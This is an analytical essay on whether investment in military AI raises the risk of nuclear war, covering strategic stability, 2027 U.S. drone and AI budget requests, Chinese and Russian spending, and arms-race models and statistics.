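# Does investment in military AI raise the risk of nuclear war, and is the risk specific to AI?

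## The claim and what it would take to show it

Military AI is software that does military tasks people once thought needed human intelligence, from sorting satellite images to steering drones and advising commanders. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military AI. Many analysts argue that the investment in AI makes nuclear war more likely. Others think they exaggerate the risk, or that some uses of AI would reduce it. Limits on AI could reduce the danger if it comes from AI itself, but may only move the money to other weapons if it comes from rival states arming against each other.

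The worry is mostly about AI in conventional forces and its indirect effect on nuclear escalation, meaning the passage of a crisis or conventional war to nuclear threats, alerts or use. Little of the serious debate concerns a machine that launches missiles on its own. Governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), though they have made no formal commitments to renounce it. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe nuclear uses of AI as a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

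### The causal chain

The claim has four stages. First, a state spends money on military AI. Second, the spending produces a capability that the state's forces field. Third, that capability changes what a rival believes about its own safety, or leaves decision-makers less time. Fourth, in a crisis, the changed belief or the shorter decision time leads to the use of nuclear weapons.

Each link between these stages can fail. Spending does not automatically produce capability. Perry World House argues that militaries gain more from building a technology into training, doctrine and routine than from inventing it, and that this integration is slow. For years, a large budget may buy little that would matter in a crisis.

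The link from capability to belief is looser, because a rival can fear a capability before it exists. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. A system for tracking missile launchers, for example, can unsettle a rival even if it works poorly. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as an earlier technology whose pursuit fed an arms race whether or not it was viable. On this view, a speech or a line in a budget might be enough to alarm a rival.

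The last link in the causal chain requires a crisis, which will usually have a cause other than AI, such as a border dispute or an alliance commitment. AI adds to the risk at this point only if the leaders would otherwise have stopped short of nuclear war.

Because the links come in sequence, their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each of the three had a 50% chance of holding given the one before, the whole route would have a one in eight chance of holding. Good evidence for one link, such as AI shortening decision times, is therefore not enough to establish the claim. But several routes may be open at once, and their risks add up. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* treats the routes separately for this reason and lists questions for each. A degraded information environment, in which leaders misjudge what is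 happening, raises different questions from an incident between autonomous conventional weapons.

### What keeps nuclear states from striking first

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, which is believable only if enough weapons would survive an attack. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike is called a second-strike capability. Missiles in fixed silos have become less likely to survive as weapons have grown more accurate, so nuclear states put warheads on submarines and on launchers that move by road or rail. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Anything that helps one side find submarines or mobile launchers improves its counterforce capability and weakens the other side's second-strike capability.

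Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. It can break down even if no one is planning a first strike. When a state acquires the means to destroy its rival's forces, the rival cannot be sure it won't attack, and in a crisis may fire its own weapons before it loses them. The remedies have their own dangers. Geist and Lohn observe that the threat of large, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack, but that it could be disastrous in a tense standoff, where a misread signal could trigger the retaliation.

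One such remedy is launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to retaliate after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. This lets the state use missiles that would not survive the attack, but it must read the warning correctly within minutes. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI report in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that Russia and the United States have this posture and France does not, and that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. The same AI system could therefore do more harm in one rivalry than in another.

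Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, for example to pre-empt an attack it believes is imminent or to stop a conventional defeat. It is inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. SIPRI's researchers classify mistaken or unauthorised acts separately, as accidental escalation, but "inadvertent" can cover both because no side wants the outcome in either case. Conventional war creates many opportunities for inadvertent escalation. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An attacker trying only to blind or disarm conventional forces could therefore hit part of the nuclear system, and the victim might respond as though its deterrent were under attack.

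### Replacing the AI

Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether military AI introduces new risks, worsens existing ones or fundamentally alters the nature of nuclear escalation. They leave the question open. One of their examples, an opponent corrupting the data from which a targeting system learns, comes close to a new risk. The nature of escalation would arguably change if machine-made assessments became so pervasive in intelligence and advice that leaders still made the decisions but could no longer judge them. Most of the other examples are existing risks that AI could worsen. SIPRI treats the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems as an existing hazard that AI may amplify. The same goes for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, which militaries have faced for as long as they have had automated systems.

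"Worsens an existing risk" is a low bar, though. Almost any effective weapon would clear it. To find out what AI contributes, one has to compare it with something, and the natural comparison is a non-AI capability of equal military value. Take the risk of nuclear use between two rivals in three situations: with the AI system (R1), with the substitute in its place (R2), and with neither (R3). The total increase in risk then splits in two:

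R1 − R3 = (R1 − R2) + (R2 − R3)

The first bracket is the AI-specific effect, the part of the danger that goes away when the substitute replaces the AI. The second is the general arms-racing effect, which any comparable build-up between the same rivals would produce. The AI-specific effect would be negative if the AI were safer than the substitute.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that other technologies that seem to speed up war, such as hypersonic missiles, could push states towards similarly risky launch postures. He considers AI unique in combining speed with overconfidence and the handing of judgment to an algorithm. Geist and Lohn wrote that AI's challenge to stability was "not unique" to the technology but more acute, because AI was advancing quickly and affected so many parts of nuclear strategy.

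Suppose a state wants to find its rival's mobile missile launchers, but its analysts cannot get through the satellite photographs before the launchers move. It could buy software that flags likely launchers for a person to check, or it could buy more satellites and hire several hundred more analysts. Assume that either option cuts the time between taking a photograph and confirming a launcher's location from six hours to one.

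Most of the rival's problem is the same whether people or AI do the searching. Its launchers are easier to find, its second strike looks less safe, and it has the same reasons to build more warheads or loosen its rules for launch. The attacker's difficulties are also the same, since a launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. These are effects of arms racing in general and are not specific to AI.

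AI still differs from satellites in two ways. First, a rival can count satellites but will struggle to judge software from outside. Singer makes the general point in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that states could count each other's ships, tanks and even nuclear weapons, but AI capability is far harder to estimate. A rival that cannot estimate it may assume the worst, and that extra fear is specific to AI. Second, the software can fail in its own way. Geist and Lohn describe changes to an image, too small for a person to see, that make a recognition program report whatever the attacker chooses. This could either weaken or strengthen stability. The state that owns the software might act on a false picture, but a rival confident of fooling the software would worry less about its own launchers. On these assumptions, including my figures of six hours and one hour,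 most of the danger seems to remain after the swap.

The most questionable assumption is that a state could afford the analysts. If matching the software took fifty thousand of them, no state would hire them, and AI would have made possible a danger that was otherwise too expensive to create. The fair comparison would then be with something else of similar military value that the state could buy, perhaps more strike aircraft, and the answer might change.

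### Where the claim comes from

Strategists linked computers with nuclear war long before the current AI boom. In the late 1950s, Herman Kahn imagined "doomsday machines", computers programmed to retaliate against unacceptable provocations, to illustrate how not to conduct nuclear strategy. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers.

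The modern form of the claim comes largely from Geist and Lohn, who wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In May and June 2017 RAND held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040, with 16, 19 and 15 participants drawn from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry. Participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could severely compromise stability, but they disagreed on how and why. Those whom Geist and Lohn call Complacents thought the relevant tasks were too hard for AI. Alarmists thought that even a barely working system would frighten adversaries and might fail in use. Subversionists stressed that an opponent could trick the AI, which might steady or upset the balance. The agreement calls for some caution as evidence, because many participants at the first workshop were RAND's own researchers, and Geist and Lohn suspected that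 the complacent view was underrepresented. In an account carried by the World Economic Forum (2018), one co-author described the central fear that people who think they will lose if they hesitate may get "itchier trigger fingers", even with humans still in control.

Later work broadened the question. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and identified opportunities as well as risks, including better confidence in attack warnings. In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met in Washington for the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Participants objected to sorting opinion into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" camps because the risk varied so much with the use. That month New START, the last treaty limiting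 American and Russian strategic forces, expired without a successor. Public appeals have since become more forceful. In July a gathering of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear war, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026).

Three positions now dominate the debate. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball argues that AI undermines stability because it leaves less time for judgment, encourages automation bias and may guide attacks on nuclear-related sites. Messmer argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI could instead help prevent escalation if states properly understand the risks when they build it into early warning. Singer sees the real danger as people, who will race, miscalculate and have to decide at machine speed.

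These positions overlap more than they first appear to. Kimball and Singer both worry about having less time to make decisions, but Singer would put arms-control effort into hypersonic delivery systems first, while Kimball would start with a formal commitment to human control over nuclear use. Pessimists and optimists differ largely in how sensibly they expect armed forces to behave. Horowitz points out that many of the alarming arguments depend on militaries acting against their own interest in having weapons that work and keeping control of escalation. He also thinks both camps may be right at different stages of a technology's life.

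### Indirect evidence

No state has used a nuclear weapon because of AI, so there is no case to study. The only wartime uses of nuclear weapons were the two American bombings of Japan in 1945. Horowitz says the evidence for an empirical assessment is lacking.

The existing evidence is about single links in the causal chain. Older automation has produced near misses, notably in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. Psychologists have tested how far people defer to automated advice, though not with a nuclear war at stake. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear states, a role that Singer thinks no government would give them. Engineers can calculate how many weapons it would take to destroy a moving launcher, but they can't calculate how frightened the country that owns it would be.

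Changes in nuclear states' behavior are perhaps the strongest evidence, but even these are hard to interpret. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 gives more weight to attacks from the air as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly includes drones alongside aircraft and missiles. SIPRI connects this with Russian concern over drone incursions during the war with Ukraine. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. A deployed capability therefore seems to have changed a nuclear state's stated threshold for nuclear use, which is most of the causal chain from investment to nuclear war. But Russia did not respond to those strikes with nuclear weapons, and listing drones with ordinary aircraft and missiles suggests concern about what a drone can hit, whether software or a remote pilot is steering it.

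## How much is spent on military AI and what the money buys

The clearest figures on military AI spending come from the United States, where the Pentagon requested a very large increase for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. By late November Congress had enacted none of it and looked likely to refuse most of it.

### The American request

The Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software for coordinating them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* describes the group as the successor to Replicator, a Biden-era effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones. The request is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026, but that multiple exaggerates the growth in spending because other parts of the Pentagon were already buying drones or AI.

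A second figure, $58.5 billion for AI and command and control, circulates alongside the first, and some of the money could be counted twice. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), issued under the Pentagon's new name, lists $53.6 billion for drones and, on separate lines, $48.9 billion for AI. The autonomy group's other $1 billion comes from the regular budget. If the $58.5 billion includes all of the $48.9 billion, the remaining $9.6 billion must come from the regular budget too, and the two headline figures can overlap by at most the group's $1 billion. Together they come to about $113 billion.

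That is 7.5% of the $1.5 trillion the administration wants for national defence. The department would get $1.45 trillion, and most of the rest would go to the Energy Department, which builds nuclear warheads.

### What Congress has done with it

Nearly all the new money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass a budget bill without the 60 votes that most legislation needs. The administration put $350 billion of its defence request into a reconciliation package, including $53.6 billion of the $54.6 billion for the autonomy group, a move Breaking Defense called a gamble. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, told reporters that reconciliation suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology because it would give the department more freedom over when to commit the money.

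The attempt to get $350 billion for defence through reconciliation has gone badly. In July the House passed its regular Pentagon bill, worth more than $1 trillion, and a blueprint for a reconciliation package (McDaniel, 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). The blueprint had room for only $60 billion in defence money and passed by two votes (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*), and the Senate did not vote on a blueprint before the November midterm elections. On 14 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). A month later he described the full $350 billion as a minimum (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*).

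Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and take over in January, which closes this route for Republicans. House Republicans said the package had no chance of passing without matching spending cuts (Santaliz, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported on 23 November that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and that the final defence budget would probably be closer to $1 trillion.

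Some of the autonomy money may survive in the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's draft spending bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the autonomy group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would have about $4 billion, which is 7% of what the Pentagon sought but nearly 18 times what the group had the year before.

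The money for AI computing has probably fared worse. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their regular bill. Munitions, missile defence, F-35 fighters and the autonomy group appear to account for about $59 billion of that, which would leave at most about $10 billion of the $46 billion that the Pentagon wanted for AI infrastructure. The bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was a committee draft in mid-November and could still change, because the House and Senate would have to agree on a final version.

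Even money that Congress approves can take a long time to become equipment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee wants steady annual funding instead, since manufacturers are unlikely to expand a factory for a single year's orders. A rival might react to the $54.6 billion request even if fewer drones arrive than planned.

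### What the money would buy

The reconciliation request is the best public source on how the Pentagon would divide the money, because it breaks down the proposed drone and AI spending by purpose.

| Purpose | Request, $ billion | What it includes |
|---|---:|---|
| Drones and other unmanned vehicles | 16.9 | Machines for air, land, sea and underwater use |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
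| Drone logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Drone operators and training | 4.3 | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |
| Software for coordinating drones | 4.5 | Mission control, interfaces and testing |
| AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 | Data centres and portable computers for use in the field |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| "Pace setting" AI projects | 0.5 | Cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

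Only $4.5 billion of the $53.6 billion for drones, or 8%, is clearly for the software that would let them work together. Some of the vehicles will carry their own AI, but the budget does not separate the cost of that AI from the cost of motors, airframes and explosives. The rest of the drone money would buy things that remotely piloted drones would need just as much, such as spare parts, storage and trained crews. Defending bases against drones might even reduce the pressure to escalate, because a commander who expects to lose aircraft on the ground has a reason to use them early.

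The money for computing is harder to interpret. The Department of War wants to replace scattered clusters of processors with shared, government-owned infrastructure, including regional centres alongside its military commands. The same processors could summarise maintenance records one week and search satellite images for missile launchers the next, so counting them would not show what they are used for.

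No AI budget line is specifically for targeting or intelligence. The $500 million for pace-setting projects covers intelligence reports, among other things, and the classified $2.4 billion could include targeting. The $9.6 billion presumed to be in the regular budget may also cover command software and some intelligence work. The reconciliation request separately includes $7.7 billion to expand a network of radar satellites that track aircraft, which the department does not present as an AI programme. That spending may matter as much as the AI lines to a rival worried about its forces being found.

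Nuclear command and control, the system through which a state detects an attack and orders a launch, appears only inside a $1.9 billion line for modernising how the Pentagon buys equipment. That line also covers supply-chain software and changes to acquisition programmes, and it gives no separate amount for nuclear command and control and no indication that AI is part of it. The regular budget also pays for nuclear command systems, and AI could be a small component of a much larger contract. Based on the public figures, American spending on AI for nuclear command could be close to nothing or hundreds of millions of dollars. Scharre and Depp's finding that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon fits the lower end.

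### China and Russia

China publishes a total for its defence budget but no figure for military AI. Outsiders have to estimate it from contracts and public requests for bids, which leave out secret purchases. A contract for a ship or an aircraft may also include AI without giving its price. State laboratories and commercial companies also develop software that the armed forces can later adopt at little cost to the military budget. Converting the visible spending into dollars introduces another error, since wages and components are cheaper in China.

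*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is one of the few attempts to estimate the Chinese military's total spending on AI. It used public contracts from 2020 to arrive at a figure of more than $1.6 billion a year. That figure is too old to compare with the American request for 2027, and it is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

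CSET's researchers later examined more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests involving AI. The requests covered uses such as command, surveillance and targeting, but none was for AI to make nuclear decisions. This is some evidence that China is not handing launch decisions to software, or at least not buying such software openly. But the organisations that run its nuclear forces have good reason to keep such work classified or do it themselves, so the study would probably have found no requests even if a programme existed. The requests also record only what offices hoped to buy. They do not show whether the systems were delivered or worked, and they cannot be added up into a budget.

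Russia's spending on military AI is even harder to assess, because Russia classifies much of its military spending and gives no total for AI. The war in Ukraine has led it to buy many drones, but a total for drones doesn't show how much went to AI, because it combines drones that a pilot controls all the way to the target with drones that can finish the attack on their own.

The United States may look like it is driving the competition in military AI partly because it is the one that publishes its budget requests.

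### Arms race or competition over adoption

An arms race is a rapid, simultaneous military build-up by rival states, each reacting to the other. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit this definition. About 1% of the American defence budget went to AI, far too little to resemble the great naval or nuclear build-ups. Scharre also thought AI was poorly suited to an arms race because it is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout an armed force, more like the computer than the battleship. He saw states as competing to adopt AI faster and use it better than their rivals. He thought this competition could still be dangerous, because a military in a hurry may field systems before testing them properly.

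The 2027 request exceeds Scharre's 1% figure, though by how much depends on what counts as AI. The whole $113 billion is 7.5% of the defence request, but it includes storage sites and drone defences. Counting only the drone-coordination software, the classified programme, the pace-setting projects and the $9.6 billion presumed to be in the regular budget gives $17 billion, or 1.1%, almost exactly Scharre's figure. Adding the $46 billion for computing raises the share to 4.2%, about four times Scharre's figure. This seems the fairest of the three counts, because leaving out computing is difficult to defend when large AI models need so much of it to train and run.

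But these are shares of a request, which Congress may not approve in full. Suppose Congress provides the $9.6 billion and about $4 billion for the autonomy group, but none of the computing money. The total would be about $13.6 billion, or 1.3% of the Senate's $1.07 trillion bill, even with the group's drones included. Scharre's description of the budget would still be roughly right in 2027.

A small share of the defence budget would not rule out an arms race in AI. Nuclear forces take less than a tenth of the American defence budget, yet the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build them. Software is also easy to copy, so spending could understate how quickly a capability spreads. Whether the rivals are reacting to each other matters more than the percentage, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Department of War says that its AI projects should help it stay ahead of its adversaries,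 which is consistent with a race. But it justifies the drone purchases by the lessons of recent wars, and the computing centres partly by the waste in its current arrangements. Both reasons would hold without a Chinese build-up. The Chinese procurement requests show wide interest in AI, but not that Beijing is speeding up in response to an American programme.

The term "arms race" therefore reasonably describes what the Pentagon has asked for, but it is doubtful as a description of what the United States and China have demonstrably done. The competition to adopt AI that Scharre described is easier to document, and it can still feed a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe.

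AI is also a small part of a broader build-up. The administration sought a 44% increase in military spending, according to Mesa, and more than nine-tenths of its request would pay for things other than AI and drones. The Senate's draft includes $42 billion for shipbuilding, an extra $250 million for a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield over the United States. When the reconciliation package faltered, senators made room in the regular budget for munitions, missile defence and fighters ahead of most of the AI computing. They said that programmes needing money every year belonged there, so the choice may reflect budget procedure as much as strategy. Even so, a legislature that thought it was losing an AI arms race would probably have given AI computing a higher priority.

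## Whether arms races lead to war, and what nuclear weapons change

Disputes that follow an arms race turn into wars more often than other disputes. It is much less clear that the race causes the wars, and the pattern seems to disappear among the major powers after 1945, when some of them had nuclear weapons.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that great armaments led inevitably to war, and that many people at the time agreed.

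Call the two countries' levels of arms x and y. Richardson assumed that each side's arms grow with the rival's arms and with its own grievances, and shrink as the cost becomes harder to bear:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how strongly cost restrains each country, and g and h are the countries' grievances, which are negative if a country is content. The race settles at a fixed level if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the restraint from cost outweighs mutual fear. If kl is greater, any increase in arms leads to further increases.

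Suppose two countries each spend $30 billion a year on arms, with g and h at 10 and a and b at 0.4. If each reacts to the other with a strength of 0.2, kl is 0.04, which is less than ab, at 0.16. Each country's spending rises at first by $4 billion a year, then more slowly, and levels off at $50 billion. If the strength of reaction is 0.5 instead, kl is 0.25, which is more than ab, and spending grows without limit.

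| Years from the start | Each side's spending if the reaction is 0.2, $ billion | If the reaction is 0.5, $ billion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 43 | 114 |
| 10 | 47 | 253 |
| 20 | 50 | 861 |

In Richardson's model, as in the security dilemma, an arms race can escalate without limit even if neither side has a grievance. If both countries in the second example are content, with g and h at −2, they still race from $30 billion, because fear adds more to their spending than cost and contentment take away. If they start below $20 billion, they disarm. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness of this sort.

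Richardson tested the model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase grew with the total, almost exactly in a straight line, and the slope implied a runaway arms race, although he had only four data points.

The best-known arms race of those years was the naval race between Britain and Germany. Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which Smith gives as a real example of a reaction rule. After 1906 the two countries competed in dreadnoughts, a new type of big-gun battleship. By about 1912 Germany had largely stopped trying to catch up and was shifting money to its army. A crisis in the Balkans led to war two years later. The naval race had cooled by then, but the continental powers' military budgets were still accelerating, so the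 land race is more likely to have been a cause.

Smith points out that a runaway arms race in Richardson's equations could end in bankruptcy rather than war. Rapid growth in arms on both sides also does not prove that they are reacting to each other, because domestic arms industries or a third country that frightens them both could produce the same growth. Richardson himself said the equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and most surveys of later work find only limited evidence that stable equations of this kind describe real military spending.

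### When states can choose to attack

Unlike Richardson's model, the one in *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) lets states make decisions and use the weapons they build. In each round, two states choose whether to add a unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and chooses whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender.

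Two equally matched states keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If winning takes twice the rival's units (m = 2), they stop at two each, because three against two is not enough. If m is 1.5 they stop at three each, and if m is 1.1 they stop at eleven. Weapons that favour the attacker therefore lead to larger arsenals, but between equals the build-up does not by itself cause war. A state that failed to keep up would be in more danger.

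War can still happen in two ways. Equal states may fight at the outset if building up to a safe level would cost more than it is worth, and Fearon adds that the prospect of a costly race could make leaders readier to take risks in other crises. Unequal states can end up at war during the race. Fearon pairs a state that wants territory with one that only wants to be safe. The aggressor doesn't want to pay for an army it cannot use, nor the peaceful state for a defence it may not need, so neither can be sure what the other will do. Occasionally the aggressor builds when its neighbour does not, and then attacks.

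In Fearon's five worked examples of such a pair, the overall chance of war is between about 0.2% and 1.5%, but it rises to between 2.5% and 46% once both states have built a first unit. Fearon chose the inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not real-world estimates, but they show how a race could be fairly safe on average and still be dangerous once it is well under way.

The basic model leaves out any advantage from striking first and any uncertainty about the other state's aims or arms, both of which matter a great deal for nuclear weapons.

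In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether arming was a country's best option. A country with an aggressive neighbour may be right to arm even if that provokes a war, because the alternatives are worse. Glaser reserves the word "dangerous" for build-ups that do not fit a country's situation, which can happen when domestic interests distort its policy. The correlation between arms races and wars could therefore come from sensible responses to real threats or from avoidable mistakes, and only the mistakes would be a reason for restraint.

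An article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that arms races do not cause war and that every war that followed a build-up happened because the attacked state was weak. The claim is difficult to test because attackers nearly always think their victims are weak enough to beat. It also fits 1914 badly, when German generals wanted war sooner rather than later partly because Russia was getting stronger.

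### Counting races and wars

In 1979, Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes involving major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two growth rates to get an index of arms racing. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's index in 1983. The index could also give a high score when only one state was arming. Wallace had split the two world wars into separate pairs of countries, and these made up most of the wars in his data. In Diehl's reanalysis, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of the 73 that did not follow one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

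In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by combining the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation to war was positive and statistically significant in every combination. In one that used Diehl's measure, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 17 of the 204 other disputes. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

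Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals show a similar pattern. War followed in 20 of the 95 cases where a mutual build-up was already under way, and in 180 of the 2,229 cases without one. These data count each pair of countries separately, so a large war still appears many times.

An odds ratio puts the four results on one scale. In Sample's figures, 14 disputes after an arms race became wars and 39 did not, so the odds of war were 14/39, or 0.36. Without a race, the odds were 17/187, or 0.09. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.9, so the odds of war were about four times as high after a race.

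| Data | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 104 |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 2.1 |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.9 |
| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 3.0 |

Wallace's figure is an unreliable outlier. The other estimates suggest that disputes after an arms race are two to three times as likely to become wars as other disputes, though roughly three-quarters still do not. Most wars also start without an arms race. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) found an arms race before only 13 of 79 wars between 1816 and 1992.

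### Whether the race is the cause

States arm when they expect to fight. If a government sees a war coming in three years and starts buying weapons, the build-up will precede the war without causing it. Every figure in the table could partly reflect this reverse causation.

Long-standing hostility could also cause both the arms race and the war. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found that arms races raised the likelihood of war in "locked-in" rivalries, where the two states had already been through many disputes. A race between states with little history of conflict may therefore be much less likely to end in war. Sample (2012), however, found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely among rivals and non-rivals alike. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) argued that simple two-way comparisons could not tell a direct effect from an indirect or spurious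 one.

Another problem is that all four rows of the table include only disputes that had already broken out, so they leave out any that a build-up deterred. In a hypothetical example, 100 pairs of states race and 100 do not. Deterrence limits the racing pairs to 20 disputes, five of which become wars. The other pairs have 60 disputes, and five of those also become wars. A study of disputes would show that 25% became wars after a race and 8% without one, much like the real figures, even though racing made no difference to the number of wars.

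Gibler and colleagues designed their study to avoid this problem. They looked for arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed, and found that races were associated with more disputes and more wars. This is the best evidence against the idea that racing usually deters conflict, but it doesn't rule out that rivals arm because they already expect conflict.

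*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a much larger study, reached a more reassuring result. It followed 161 countries over 75 years and counted any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths a year. A country that raised its military spending by 12%, the average yearly change in either direction, was no more likely to be in conflict over the next few years. Ten years later it was about 2% less likely, relative to an average risk of 26%. Reverse causation should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the lack of a short-run increase in conflict is fairly good evidence against an immediate effect.

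However, the long-run fall came entirely from fighting between governments and non-state groups such as rebels. Spending had no discernible effect on wars between states. When Benmelech and Monteiro examined pairs of countries, joint spending also made no significant difference to direct conflict. They found a fall of about 5% after ten years only when they included indirect conflict, such as one state supporting the other's enemies. Their broader conclusion that spending deters conflict between states therefore depends on counting indirect conflict.

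Two other details make the study less reassuring. The short-run link was positive in data up to 1997 and faded afterwards, as civil wars came to dominate the record. An ordinary 12% change in one country's budget is also very different from a rapid build-up by two rivals, so the study could miss an effect that only appears in real arms races.

There is some evidence that arms races in general raise the risk of conventional war, perhaps by a lot between states that are already hostile. The United States and China have a long-running rivalry over Taiwan, so they are closer to the cases where Rider, Findley and Diehl found the danger than to the average pair of countries, although both also have nuclear weapons.

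### When both sides have nuclear weapons

Sample (2000) found that arms races made disputes more likely to escalate before the Second World War but not after it. When she accounted for nuclear weapons, the probability of war during a mutual build-up fell to 0.05. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), she extended the work to smaller states and again found no pattern of escalation among major states after 1945.

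Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, though the post-war world differed in other ways too. Two large alliances divided Europe, and their borders there stayed mostly fixed. Territorial disputes were the most likely to escalate in Sample's data, so having fewer of them among the major powers could explain part of the change.

Gibler and colleagues compared pairs of rivals. No pair in which both states had nuclear weapons had gone to war, but such pairs were more likely to get into militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or limited uses of force. In 1999, after the study's data ended, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought at Kargil, and many researchers count that as a war.

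The stability-instability paradox predicts roughly this pattern of fewer wars and more disputes. If both sides have a secure second-strike capability, neither can sensibly start a nuclear war, so each may feel safer starting a smaller conflict. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, traces the idea to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart in 1956 and to Glenn Snyder, whose name became attached to it after 1965. During the Cold War, it led American strategists to worry that the Soviet Union would feel free to invade Western Europe. To deter an invasion, many of them wanted to make a conventional war there more likely to escalate into a global nuclear one, so that Moscow could not count on keeping it limited.

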